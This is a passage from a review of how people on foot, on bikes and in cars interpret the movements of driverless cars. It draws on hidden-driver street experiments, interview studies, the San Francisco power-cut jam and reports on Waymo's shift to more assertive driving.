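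They propose replacing the rare collision with a milder, more frequent penalty. A horn or a jet of water would work in theory, but they prefer to have the vehicle make the pedestrian uncomfortable by entering her personal space. They concede that engineers have almost no precedent for deliberately harming members of the public, even slightly, and that the legal position is unclear. The penalty is also the same for someone who misjudged the gap as for someone who stepped out for fun.

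Their own geometry suggests a limit. At distance $d_{\text{crash}}$ the car can no longer stop in time, and beyond $d_{\text{escape}}$ the pedestrian can get clear without any help from it:

$$d_{\text{crash}}=vt+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},\qquad d_{\text{escape}}=vt+\frac{wv}{v_p}$$

Here $v$ and $w$ are the car's speed and width, $v_p$ is her walking speed, $t$ is the reaction time (assumed to be the same for both), $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is gravity. At 30 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, friction of 0.7, a car 1.8 metres wide and a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the two distances are about 13 and 19 metres. Between these distances, in what Camara and Fox call the trust zone, only the car can prevent a collision. If she can tell from 40 metres that the car is approaching assertively, she can still wait or hurry, but if she can tell only at 15 metres, when she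 is already in the road, her safety depends entirely on the car.

Planned influence therefore becomes coercion when it works by making a person's legitimate choice worse. This is clearest when she has priority or can no longer get out of the way. The distinction began to matter in practice when Waymo made its robotaxis more assertive. The nested optimisation can't make this distinction by itself, because it treats a driver who brakes out of fear the same as one who brakes because he understands what the car intends. To prevent coercion, designers would have to forbid certain movements or include the other person's losses in the car's reward. In the game at the start of this section, a car that counted her five seconds as equal to its own would gain nothing by making her wait.

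## Street experiments with hidden drivers and test vehicles

In the experiments on the game of chicken, how much people seemed to fear a collision depended heavily on how safe the setting felt. To avoid this problem, some researchers observe how people react to a seemingly driverless car on streets they use every day, without telling them they are in an experiment. Researchers began doing this before the law allowed driverless cars on those streets, so they hid the driver.

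### A driver dressed as a car seat

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) describe the method they developed at Stanford University. California then required a person in the driver's seat of every automated test car, so the researchers disguised the driver as the seat. The costume was a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the head. The driver wore black gloves and held only the bottom of the steering wheel. The researchers also put "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers on the car, an electric Volkswagen Golf, and mounted sensors on it as props.

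They call this a breaching experiment, a sociology technique in which the experimenter breaks an everyday expectation and watches how people cope. Cameras record the encounter, and interviewers then approach the people involved. To avoid suggesting the answer, the Stanford interviewers first asked people to describe what had happened, and only later asked whether they could tell that there was no driver.

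Hiding the driver in a costume lets researchers observe whether people cross, pause or go around a car when they can see its motion but no driver, in a place where a mistake could hurt them. Because the hidden driver still sees the pedestrian and brakes as a person would, the method can't show how people would respond to a computer's driving. Each encounter also lasts only a few seconds, so the method reveals little about people who meet such cars every day.

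The disguise also failed under close attention when Ford and Virginia Tech sent a van with a hidden driver through Arlington, Virginia. The van drew a lot of attention on local social media, and a television journalist then discovered the driver, according to IBTimes UK.

The driver can take the costume off, so researchers can compare how people respond to the same car when it is driven normally. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), each cyclist passed a car eight times, and the driver wore the costume for four of those passes. The Stanford study did not make this comparison.

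### The first encounters at Stanford

Rothenbücher and his colleagues worked at two places on the campus over three days in 2015, a car park exit where cars had to stop for pedestrians and a traffic circle full of cyclists. A coordinator radioed the direction and speed of approaching pedestrians to the driver, who tried to reach the crosswalk just as they did. The cameras recorded 67 people, 49 of them at the crosswalk, and the team interviewed 30.

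Seven researchers watched the footage together and judged that nearly everyone crossed normally. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided the car by walking around it. With so few cases, the true share of people who would do this could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. Both people who walked around the car did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Others slowed down or paused briefly when the car restarted, but the researchers don't say how many.

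These hesitations are better evidence than the dozens of smooth crossings that people were reading the car's motion. Where cars have to stop, people will probably walk in front of a stopped car whatever information they rely on. But some people changed what they were doing when a car that looked the same began to move again.

Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 said they had noticed that there was no driver, four were unsure and two had not noticed. Slightly more, 26, thought the car was driving itself, so a few may have inferred this from the stickers and sensors without seeing an empty seat. These figures are probably higher than they would be among all passers-by, because people who were curious about the car had more reason to stop for an interview, and the interviewers explained the study's purpose before asking questions.

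People were also forgiving. One pedestrian was upset when the car crept forward, but said a human driver would have provoked a much worse reaction. Of the 22 people who commented on whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said it had and only one said it hadn't. Some of this patience may have come from the car's novelty and the location near Silicon Valley.

### Crossing without noticing

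Moore and her colleagues used the method in the everyday-traffic study mentioned earlier, *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, in which everyone crossed in front of the car. The companion piece *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019) adds that people crossed with little hesitation and that most paid little attention to the car's apparent lack of a driver.

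Some pedestrians cross without noticing that the driver's seat looks empty. They can't have been waiting for a nod from the driver, so their crossing supports the view that the car's motion is enough. But it doesn't show how they would treat a car they knew to be driverless, because they thought this one was ordinary. Only people who notice can show that, and their reactions vary.

In *¡Vamos!*, Currano, Park and colleagues (2018) took the method to Mexico. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* describes playful pedestrians in Mexico City who nudged their friends towards the car or walked directly in front of it. In Colima, which is more rural, people were more sceptical and more likely to let the car go first. The article gives no counts for these reactions.

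Both reactions fit Millard-Ball's game, so the same motion can lead to different decisions, depending on what people believe about the machine.

Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, repeated the experiment with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met the hidden-driver car. Groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone did, perhaps because the strange car gave them something to talk about. With a normal car, groups looked for less time than people walking alone. One person called the hidden-driver car "creepy" and described trying to run away from it.

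The team also showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online. They were less likely than people in the street to believe that the car was driving itself. The only significant predictor of that belief was whether they had noticed that no driver was visible.

### Nottingham, 2025

In the largest and most recent of these studies, *On face value* (2025), Large, Harvey and colleagues drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham's campus on three days. The route had three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. A second researcher sat in plain view in the back, like a robotaxi passenger, and operated the external displays. The hidden driver braked gently, kept to the 20 mph (32 km/h) limit and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross.

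The car had either no display or one of three: a face with the words "I am giving way", a picture of a car with the words "Giving way", or a strip of light that imitated an eye. Three researchers coded the behaviour of 520 pedestrians using a fixed list of actions. Two of them coded the same quarter of the footage independently, and their codes agreed 77% of the time.

Only four of the 520 pedestrians crossed behind the car. More than 80% kept their pace with each display and with no display, and some of the others stopped to take a photograph. But three of the four places were zebra crossings, where going behind the car meant leaving the crossing, so even uneasy pedestrians could easily have crossed in front of it.

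Sixty-four people answered a survey that asked what had mattered most in deciding whether to cross. Of the 62 answers to that question, 50 were about the car's speed, distance or position, and 10 were about the display. Of the 43 people who had been waiting to cross, 25 said they had not noticed a display beforehand. People may not explain a quick decision accurately, but these answers are consistent with the video, in which nearly everyone crossed in front of the car whatever it displayed.

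The face did attract attention. People took an average of 8.5 seconds to cross in front of it, compared with 7.6 seconds when there was no display, and looked at the car for 2.9 seconds instead of 1.9. Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity rather than confusion. Even so, keeping people in the road for almost a second longer is a drawback.

About 12% of the pedestrians gestured to the car, twice the share in the three-city count of encounters with ordinary drivers. Of the 63 who gestured, 47 were giving thanks and only nine were showing that they meant to cross, so most of the gestures did nothing to settle who went first. Some people may have thought they were thanking a driver.

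The survey leaves some doubt about how many people the disguise convinced. Thirty-three of the 64 respondents believed the car was driving itself, 20 were unsure and 11 didn't believe it. Large and colleagues count the unsure with the believers and conclude that the disguise worked. They think most of the sceptics were students who had spotted the driver's arms or followed the car to its parking place. The share of firm believers was much lower than at Stanford, probably in part because the researchers had added nothing to the Nottingham car to suggest it was driverless.

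People may still want an explicit signal even if they use the car's motion to decide when to cross. When Large and colleagues asked what a future AV should communicate, 25 of 35 answers named one, such as a gesture, a light or a sound. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, had found a similar wish for reassurance in Sweden. In a car park, 24 people met a car that only appeared to drive itself. When it had no display, they felt significantly less safe than when it had one, and also less safe than with a conventional car. They had received brief training on the display, so it may have reassured them more than it would untrained pedestrians. Both results are consistent with the filmed crossings, because a person can walk at a normal pace and still feel uneasy.

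### A car that brakes by itself

The Nottingham team did not record how hard its driver braked, so the exact motion those 520 people were responding to is unknown. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023) controlled the braking exactly by letting a computer drive. The car ran on a road at the University of Alcalá in Spain, with a backup driver who sat behind a lowered sun visor and never intervened.

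Thirty-two people took part in pairs, one on foot and one in the passenger seat, then swapped roles. The car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h and braked either gently, at 0.86 m/s² from 40 metres before its stopping point, or harder, at 1.73 m/s² from 20 metres. The researchers call the harder braking "aggressive", but Lau and colleagues used the same rate for the gentler of their two stops on the test track.

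In half of these runs, the car used its displays. A strip of light on the bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to slow. Inside, a screen showed the pedestrian on video and a voice announced "pedestrian detected". Before the four test runs, the car drove through the crosswalk once without stopping, so that people would not assume it always yielded.

After each run, people rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The pedestrians rated their confidence that the car would stop, and the passengers their confidence in the car. These averages are worked out from the published counts of answers:

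| | Pedestrians | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking, no displays | 5.25 | 5.94 |
| Gentle braking, displays | 6.16 | 6.16 |
| Harder braking, no displays | 4.69 | 5.00 |
| Harder braking, displays | 5.31 | 5.53 |

Pedestrians were significantly more confident when the car braked gently and when it used the light strip. The screen made passengers significantly more confident only when the car braked harder.

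Passengers were also more sensitive than pedestrians to the braking itself. When the car braked harder without displays, 24 of the 32 passengers called it somewhat or quite aggressive, compared with 11 of the 32 pedestrians, while the other 21 pedestrians thought it was adequate. Passengers can feel the car slow down, but pedestrians have to judge it from how the car appears to grow as it approaches.

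The researchers found the video frame in which each pedestrian entered the car's lane. When the car braked gently, it was farther away at that moment, and they conclude that people decided to cross earlier. As in the Leeds experiment, the distances alone can't show this. Six seconds after passing the 40-metre mark, the gently braking car is 5.6 metres from its stopping point and moving at 11 km/h, while the other car is 1.3 metres from that point and moving at 7.5 km/h. Someone who stepped out at the same moment in both runs would appear to have crossed earlier in front of the gently braking car.

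Comparing runs with and without the light strip avoids this difficulty, as long as the braking is the same. When the car braked gently, people entered its lane while it was significantly farther away with the strip on than with it off, so the light saved them time. The light saved no time when the car braked harder, although people said it made them more confident. Izquierdo and colleagues infer that the risk people see in a car's motion matters more than a display.

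That may be right, but the strip's colours are another possible explanation. In the harder-braking runs, the strip stayed red until the car was 20 metres from its stopping point. People had learned that red meant the car was cruising, so they may have waited for the light to change. When people entered the car's lane in these runs, its time to arrival was significantly shorter with the strip on than with it off, which suggests that they went a little later.

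This experiment avoids one weakness of the hidden-driver studies because a machine controlled the car's motion. But the car was scripted to brake at a fixed distance and would have stopped even if the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement, whereas a hidden driver could respond to what people did. The participants, who included university staff, friends and relatives, also knew they were in a test with a backup driver on board. Pedestrians had priority at this crossing, as they did at the Stanford crosswalk and Nottingham's zebra crossings, so these studies provide little evidence about places where either side could go first.

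Afterwards, 24 of the 32 people said they were more confident about meeting an AV on foot than before, and only one was less confident. The car had yielded to them in all four test runs, so their greater confidence was reasonable, but it would be misplaced in front of a car that had not detected them.

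## Driverless cars in ordinary traffic: what recordings and interviews show

Unlike the scripted test car in Alcalá, an AV on an ordinary street has to work out whether someone wants to cross, whether to let them, and when it is its own turn to go. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined how well cars did this in "The Halting Problem" (2023).

Three researchers studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while trying out self-driving cars. They used YouTube because companies keep their cars' actual performance on the road a trade secret, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). They analysed short sequences move by move and did not count how often things went wrong. The main problem they found was that the cars were poor at judging when to give way and when someone was giving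 way to them.

### A family at the kerb

In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family then starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

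The family acted reasonably. The car's slowing looked like an offer to let them cross, and they declined it with a wave. When the car stopped anyway, it seemed to repeat the offer. A driver who wanted to go first would have gone within a second or two, so the evidence that the car was waiting for them grew the longer it stood there, and was strongest just as the car moved off.

Brown's explanation, that the car didn't understand the family's signals, is plausible, but a video shows only how a car moves, not what its software detected or planned. The software may have missed the wave, or it may just as well have detected four people standing still and predicted, after 11 seconds, that they weren't going to cross.

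Seventy videos can't show how common such failures were, because people upload what they think is worth watching, whether that's a strange failure or an impressively smooth drive. The footage also covers only systems on the road up to early 2023, and Waymo's cars have since become noticeably bolder, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). The family's side of the encounter is less dated, since people who see a car stop beside them still have to decide what the stop means.

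### What a halt can mean

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) note in *Walking with Robots* that self-driving cars often stop for no apparent reason, and other road users then can't tell whether the car is yielding to them. A stop has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Why the car has stopped | What it will do next | What a person nearby should do |
|---|---|---|
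| It is yielding | Stay until the person has passed | Go |
| It is waiting for something else, such as a turning car | Go as soon as the way is clear | Let it go |
| Its software has not settled on a plan | Possibly start at any moment | Keep clear |
| It has broken down or needs help | Stay, perhaps for minutes | Go round it |

A pedestrian can learn something from how hard a moving car is braking, but she has no movement to interpret once the car has stopped. When a human driver stops for no obvious reason, she can look through the windscreen and see the driver studying a map or beckoning to her, but a driverless car has nobody at the wheel whose behaviour could explain the stop.

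Some wrong guesses are more dangerous than others. A pedestrian who thinks a yielding car is waiting for something else loses a few seconds. If she thinks a car is yielding when its software has not yet determined whether to go, she may walk in front of it just as it starts.

Even police officers can be unsure what an AV is doing. In 2022, San Francisco officers pulled one over for driving at night without headlights. After an officer walked away from it, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes this among about a dozen publicly reported incidents.

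Engineers design driverless cars to enter a "minimal risk condition" when the software can't drive safely in the conditions it faces. The car usually slows, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights. Tandon and colleagues accept that this lowers the risk of a crash, but object that it relies on everyone else to adapt to a stationary vehicle, including ambulance crews who need to get past. A car stopped in a traffic lane affects other people very differently from one stopped at the roadside.

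### Taking turns at a four-way stop

At an American four-way stop, every driver has to stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. Drivers often arrive at nearly the same time, so they settle the order by watching who starts to move. Brown, who has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, told Stockholm University that the cars have trouble with this. They stop, then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and have to stop again.

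The delay misleads other drivers even though nobody designed it as a signal. Suppose an AV arrives one second before a human driver, who expects it to set off almost at once. When it is still stopped after three seconds, he reasonably concludes that it is letting him go first, and he starts. If the software needs four seconds to decide, the AV moves off just as he is entering the junction. Both cars brake, and the order of arrival no longer helps them settle who goes next, because both have started and then stopped.

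Brown and colleagues describe this kind of stand-off, in which a self-driving car seems to wait for another car but moves just as the other does. It then stops and starts, leaving both cars stuck for a while. In the example, a display that lit up as the self-driving car began to move would come too late. If the software had decided after one second instead of four, there would have been nothing to misunderstand. A prompt start helps only if the software is right about whose turn it is.

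### Shuttles with an operator on board

Pelikan and her colleagues search her recordings of shuttle buses for moments when an encounter stops going smoothly, then annotate the video in detail to find out why a sudden halt confused people nearby. She points out that people in traffic are often short of time, so a halt that engineers consider safe can still annoy them.

*Stopping Aside* (Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz, 2023) shows how much a person on board can do to prevent such confusion. It analyses eight hours of video from self-driving shuttles in the old town of Sion, Switzerland, in 2016 and 2017. The shuttles followed a fixed route at up to 20 km/h, with an operator who could take over. One street was 2.40 metres wide, which left about 15 centimetres on each side of the 2.11-metre-wide shuttle. Pedestrians coming the other way waited at the end of the street. Where there was slightly more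 room, they stood with their backs to the wall until the shuttle had passed.

They made this clear early. One family of six lined up along a wall within about seven and a half seconds of coming into view. People also learned about the shuttle from one another. A woman walking ahead of the shuttle, apparently unaware of it, saw another pedestrian stop at the corner and turn to face the street. She then looked over her shoulder and saw the shuttle.

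The operators often thanked people who made way with a nod, a smile or a raised hand. In one case, a man stepped back against a wall at almost the same moment as the shuttle stopped. The operator nodded, and the man walked past. The shuttle was programmed to stop for any unexpected obstacle, but Mlynář and colleagues observe that pedestrians routinely treated these stops as giving way. This mistake did no harm here because the nod could serve as permission to go. With nobody on board, the man would have had to guess how long the shuttle would stand still.

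Mlynář and colleagues ask who will thank pedestrians once the operator has gone, but for safety it matters more who will give confirmation. They found 35 cases of people making way and closely examined only 18, in which the operator acknowledged the pedestrian or the video clearly showed the pedestrian stopping or walking on, so their study can't show how often operators gave thanks or confirmation. They also acknowledge that people make way for ordinary vehicles in narrow streets, and nothing on the outside of the shuttle showed that it was driving itself.

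*Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports 187 fully recorded encounters between ten people and a vehicle on a fixed track. Some of the people consistently stopped for the vehicle, while others ignored its path whether or not they had received a warning.

Sudden stops cause the same trouble indoors. Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. When a robot stopped abruptly, people nearby sometimes stopped too, and then didn't know whether to go or wait. They had no lanes or priority rules to follow, and most passengers were encountering the robots for the first time.

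### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes videos from that evening that show several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But sometimes the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. From about 5 pm, the requests arrived faster than the workers could handle them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

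Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, and Waymo knew of two that emergency workers had moved.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The 1,593 stops of two minutes or more therefore preceded at most about 23% of those crossings. The true share must be lower, because some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. But the count leaves out shorter hesitations, and ten seconds is long enough to upset the order at a four-way stop. The figures are a better measure of how much the cars obstructed traffic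 than of how often they confused people.

It was also hard to tell whether a halted car would move again. Nearly all the cars that looked as if they had broken down were going to do so. Hazard lights warn drivers of an obstruction, but not that it might start moving while they steer round it. Tandon and colleagues describe drivers swerving round AVs that had stopped abruptly during a power cut.

Passengers also had to guess why their cars weren't moving. The Drive quotes one who waited for several minutes, phoned customer support, then got out and walked. He thought the car "just didn't know what to do" because so many people were crossing. He may have been right about his own car, but neither he nor anyone in the street could see the queue of requests that was holding up other cars.

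Experts, too, could only guess at the cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggested three possibilities: the cars had lost their wireless connection, their software had rejected the remote workers' advice, or Waymo had managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account of a backlog is closest to the third. Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, because such cars may have to be freed in a particular order.

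The jam resembled earlier ones but was larger. In January 2023, a witness said that six cars from Cruise, a Waymo competitor, had stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes while people "didn't know what to do" (Fortune, 2023). Since the power cut, Waymo has set up alerts for sudden surges in help requests from its cars. It has also set up a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often. These changes should make long halts rarer, but they won't help people interpret the ones that still happen.

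### What people say about meeting driverless cars

Recordings seldom show what people were thinking. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate. They found seven through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars and two more through those people's contacts. A recruitment agency supplied the rest, after screening out anyone who never encountered the cars. The online interviews lasted about 45 minutes and paid $25 to $80.

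| What people described | Number who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious around AVs | 19 |
| Waiting for the AV to pass | 17 |
| Responding to the AV's speed, slowing or stopping | 17 |
| Keeping a greater distance | 15 |
| Taking advantage of the AV | 10 |
| Making eye contact with the AV | 9 |

Caution was the most common reaction. One person said, "I'll wait for it to go versus crossing." Waiting makes sense for someone who doubts that the car has detected them, but it can create a stand-off if the car is waiting too. More than half of the participants (27) described AVs that had stopped or got stuck, and 18 said it was hard to know what an AV would do next.

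Some people looked for a driver's eyes even when the seat was empty. One participant found this strange and attributed it to habit. A pedestrian who looks may learn that nobody is there, but she can't learn whether the car has detected her, which 20 people were unsure about. A few of the cars had an operator on board. One participant had sometimes made eye contact with the operator, who held the car back and waved them through.

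### Taking advantage of a careful car

The ten people who described taking advantage of AVs, or seeing others do it, included drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. One said it was "very easy to cut them off" when merging, because they would stop. Another liked to wait until the last second before stepping off the kerb to make the car brake. A cyclist had ridden more and more slowly in front of a Cruise car until it stopped.

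Millard-Ball predicted that people would exploit cars that reliably yield. The merging driver is a clear example, since he gained a place in the queue at almost no risk. The cyclist gained nothing, because he had to slow down himself. He and the person at the kerb were playing with the cars, and Millard-Ball's game-theory model does not include fun as a motive. Such play may fade as the novelty wears off, but drivers should keep cutting in for as long as it works.

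Nordhoff and colleagues found that people who trusted AVs were more likely to mention taking advantage of them, while those who distrusted them were more likely to mention caution. That would make sense, because people would rely on an AV's habit of stopping only if they believed it could see them. But the researchers tested many pairs of themes. Fifty themes, for example, would make 1,225 pairs, of which about 60 would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so a single link like this is weak evidence.

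### Drivers and cyclists

Drivers complained mostly about delay. One, who always drove five miles per hour over the speed limit, was annoyed at being stuck behind an AV that drove at or below it. Ten people described speeding up to overtake. Another participant saw an AV stop in the middle of an intersection to let a car turn left, but the car couldn't turn, and traffic built up around them. A human driver would probably have noticed that the other car couldn't turn and driven on.

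Seventeen people described more frustration or anger around AVs. Ten described less, because there was nobody in the car to be angry with. Without a driver, there is nobody to signal to other road users, but also nobody to return a rude gesture.

Cyclists were more concerned about how close the cars came. One was frustrated by a car that "kept slowly going" towards them instead of stopping. Another waited at a red light beside an AV that stopped about two feet away, when cars usually leave about five. A third couldn't get a driverless car's attention with eye contact, shouting or a bell, and described feeling "really powerless". Creeping forward can help a car claim a turn, and one participant said it was the only way an AV really communicated. But it can feel like a threat to cyclists because they have no bodywork to protect them.

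Other people valued the cars' predictability. One expected an AV to do what it signalled, whereas a human driver might change their mind halfway through. Another had seen AVs slow down the same way so often that he was certain they wouldn't hit him. Even if consistent motion looks odd at first, it becomes easier to read with experience.

These interviews are good evidence that people respond in all these ways, but poor evidence of how many do. The numbers count only people who brought up a subject, and someone who often cuts in front of AVs may not have mentioned it. Nordhoff and colleagues could not check the stories. Of the 45 people who gave their education, 37 had a university degree, and members of a forum about self-driving cars presumably know more about the cars and like them more than most people do. Some of the stories concern test cars with an operator, or Teslas whose drivers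 were misusing a driver-assistance system. The journal received the paper in April 2024, so the interviews also describe an earlier generation of robotaxis.

### Measuring how people move

Measurements of pedestrians' movements could show whether the caution people describe is real. Two studies from 2026 try to do this with public data sets from sensor-equipped research cars rather than robotaxis.

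In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched 250,000 eleven-second driving scenes from six American cities for encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle nearly collided. They trained one simulated pedestrian on encounters with the research car and another on encounters with ordinary cars. The one trained on the research car reacted sooner, crossed more slowly and yielded more often.

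This agrees with the interviews, but it has several possible explanations. Pedestrians may have recognised the research car by its conspicuous sensors and become more careful. The car may also have driven differently from the others, or recorded its own encounters more accurately than those it observed from a distance. The results on yielding come from encounters that the model generated, so any error in the model affects them too.

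Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, followed 137 people who crossed in front of a research car in Boston or Singapore, away from junctions. For each second of the crossing, their model predicted whether the person would speed up or slow down. People tended to speed up when the car's image was growing quickly in their view, perhaps to get out of its way, and to slow down when the car had been closing in fast over the previous few seconds. The model was right 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The study had no ordinary cars for comparison, so these people may have been responding to the research car as they would to any other.

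## From cautious to assertive robotaxis

The people interviewed about driverless cars mostly described timid ones, which they could cut in front of or had to wait behind. During 2025, Waymo made its robotaxis drive more assertively, taking their turn or a gap promptly instead of waiting until everyone else had gone.

In June 2025, SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarised a San Francisco Chronicle ride-along with William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting how Waymo's cars behaved. Riggs was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". For example, the cars now started rolling forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company's engineers had been testing such behaviours.

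The Wall Street Journal collected more examples in December 2025. Waymos used to wait for the other car when both reached a stop sign at the same time. Now one had left a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and a driver had seen two Waymos change lanes simultaneously in a tunnel. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

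The company's confirmation leaves little doubt that the driving changed, but it is less clear by how much, because neither report includes measurements such as how many seconds a car now waits at a stop sign.

### What the new movements tell people

A pedestrian who has walked past the front of a stopped car may still have another lane to cross, which takes about two and a half seconds if the lane is 3.5 metres wide. A car that starts as soon as she has left its lane saves that time and shows the driver behind that the queue is moving again. But she hears the car that was yielding to her accelerate just behind her. Marc Schreiber, who had this experience, told the Journal that he "was taken off guard". He was already out of the car's path, so its movement put no pressure on him, but anyone a few steps behind him would have had to work out whether the car was still yielding.

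Starting promptly at a four-way stop prevents the confusion described earlier, in which a car hesitates for so long that another driver takes its turn. When a Waymo leaves alongside a neighbouring car, it may not delay the waiting drivers, since the neighbour is blocking the junction anyway, but they can no longer use the order of arrival to predict when the Waymo will go.

The cars now also pass stopped delivery trucks, even across a double yellow line. Pulling out shows the drivers behind that the car isn't queueing, and warns oncoming drivers that it is going to use their lane. The warning is useful only if it comes early enough for them to slow down.

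Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes a reporter's test ride that included two clearer implicit signals. The car crept forward at a stop sign to get a better view, which would also have shown cross traffic that it was waiting to go. Later, when another car left the Waymo stranded in an intersection as the light turned red, it backed up behind the line. The simulated car in Sadigh and colleagues' study had also backed up at an intersection, but to let a human go first. The Waymo did it to get out of the intersection, though other drivers could also see from the movement that it was not about to cross.

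### The case for assertive driving

Ludwick argues that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without making its cars more assertive. One frequent passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, had stopped taking Waymos downtown. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture from it. She now thinks the cars manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes alarm her by passing very close to other cars.

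Margines argues instead that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable", because the car does what people expect other drivers to do. This is plausible for people who have never encountered a robotaxi. Their expectations come from human drivers, so a car that waits five seconds at an empty junction will puzzle them. Harkin recommended imitating good human drivers for the same reason.

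But people who meet Waymos every day have had years to learn that the cars drive cautiously, so the new driving was less predictable to them at first, no matter how human it looked. "Human-like" also covers habits that other road users expect but dislike, such as rolling through a stop sign. The argument works best for behaviour that is both common and legal, such as taking one's turn without delay.

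Margines also claims that the more human behaviours have made the cars safer. SFist notes that it had not seen the data behind this.

### Fowler's crosswalk

The old driving style was not always cautious. In December 2024, before the reports of a change, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested whether Waymos would stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes how he took one step off the kerb, stopped, and waited to see what the car would do. He tried this more than 20 times, and the car stopped about three times in ten. Traffic, having a companion or extending a foot made no consistent difference, though he could make a car stop by darting into the road. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded over a dozen cars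 that failed to stop in one week.

Waymo replied that its software checks for signs of a pedestrian's intent, including forward motion, and accounts for how fast and how close other vehicles are. A car might not stop if the cars beside it aren't yielding. The company did not admit a violation but acknowledged room for improvement.

The reply suggests why Fowler had so much trouble. He stopped after one step because he wanted evidence that the car would yield before he went further, but software that looks for forward motion treats a stopped person as someone who is waiting. The car was already moving, so it usually went first. A policy like this also rewards the wrong behaviour, because pedestrians get to cross by darting out but not by being careful.

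Fowler argued that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever a company predicts that person will do. Such a rule is also practical, because if cars always stop when a pedestrian steps into the crosswalk, neither has to predict what the other will do.

Waymo's point about adjacent cars is stronger, because stopping can draw a pedestrian into moving traffic in the next lane, just as a "WALK" sign can. Phil Koopman, who studies AV safety at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best answer to it. He suggested that Waymos could stop conspicuously to encourage other drivers to stop too. A city could test whether human drivers would follow.

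Fowler's figures are rough. If six cars stopped in 20 attempts, the true share of robotaxis that stop at that crosswalk could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. He did not run the same test on human drivers, and he accepts that many of them don't stop either. But his test does show that a cooperative adult could stand in a crosswalk and fail to make his intent clear to a robotaxi.

### The case against

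Assertive driving benefits the passenger most, while people outside the car have to deal with its unexpected moves. Jeffries was in the back seat and Schreiber was on foot, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Fowler found riding in a Waymo relaxing, but he concluded that people are safer inside one than near it.

Some of the new driving also broke the rules, or appeared to. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. The Journal's reporter describes a car changing lanes without a signal, which deprives other drivers of the standard warning. A resident repeated a friend's account of a car that slowed at a stop sign without stopping, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, but he pointed out that rules can conflict. A driver stuck behind a delivery truck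 must not cross the double line but also must not obstruct traffic. That conflict justifies passing the truck, but not changing lanes without a signal.

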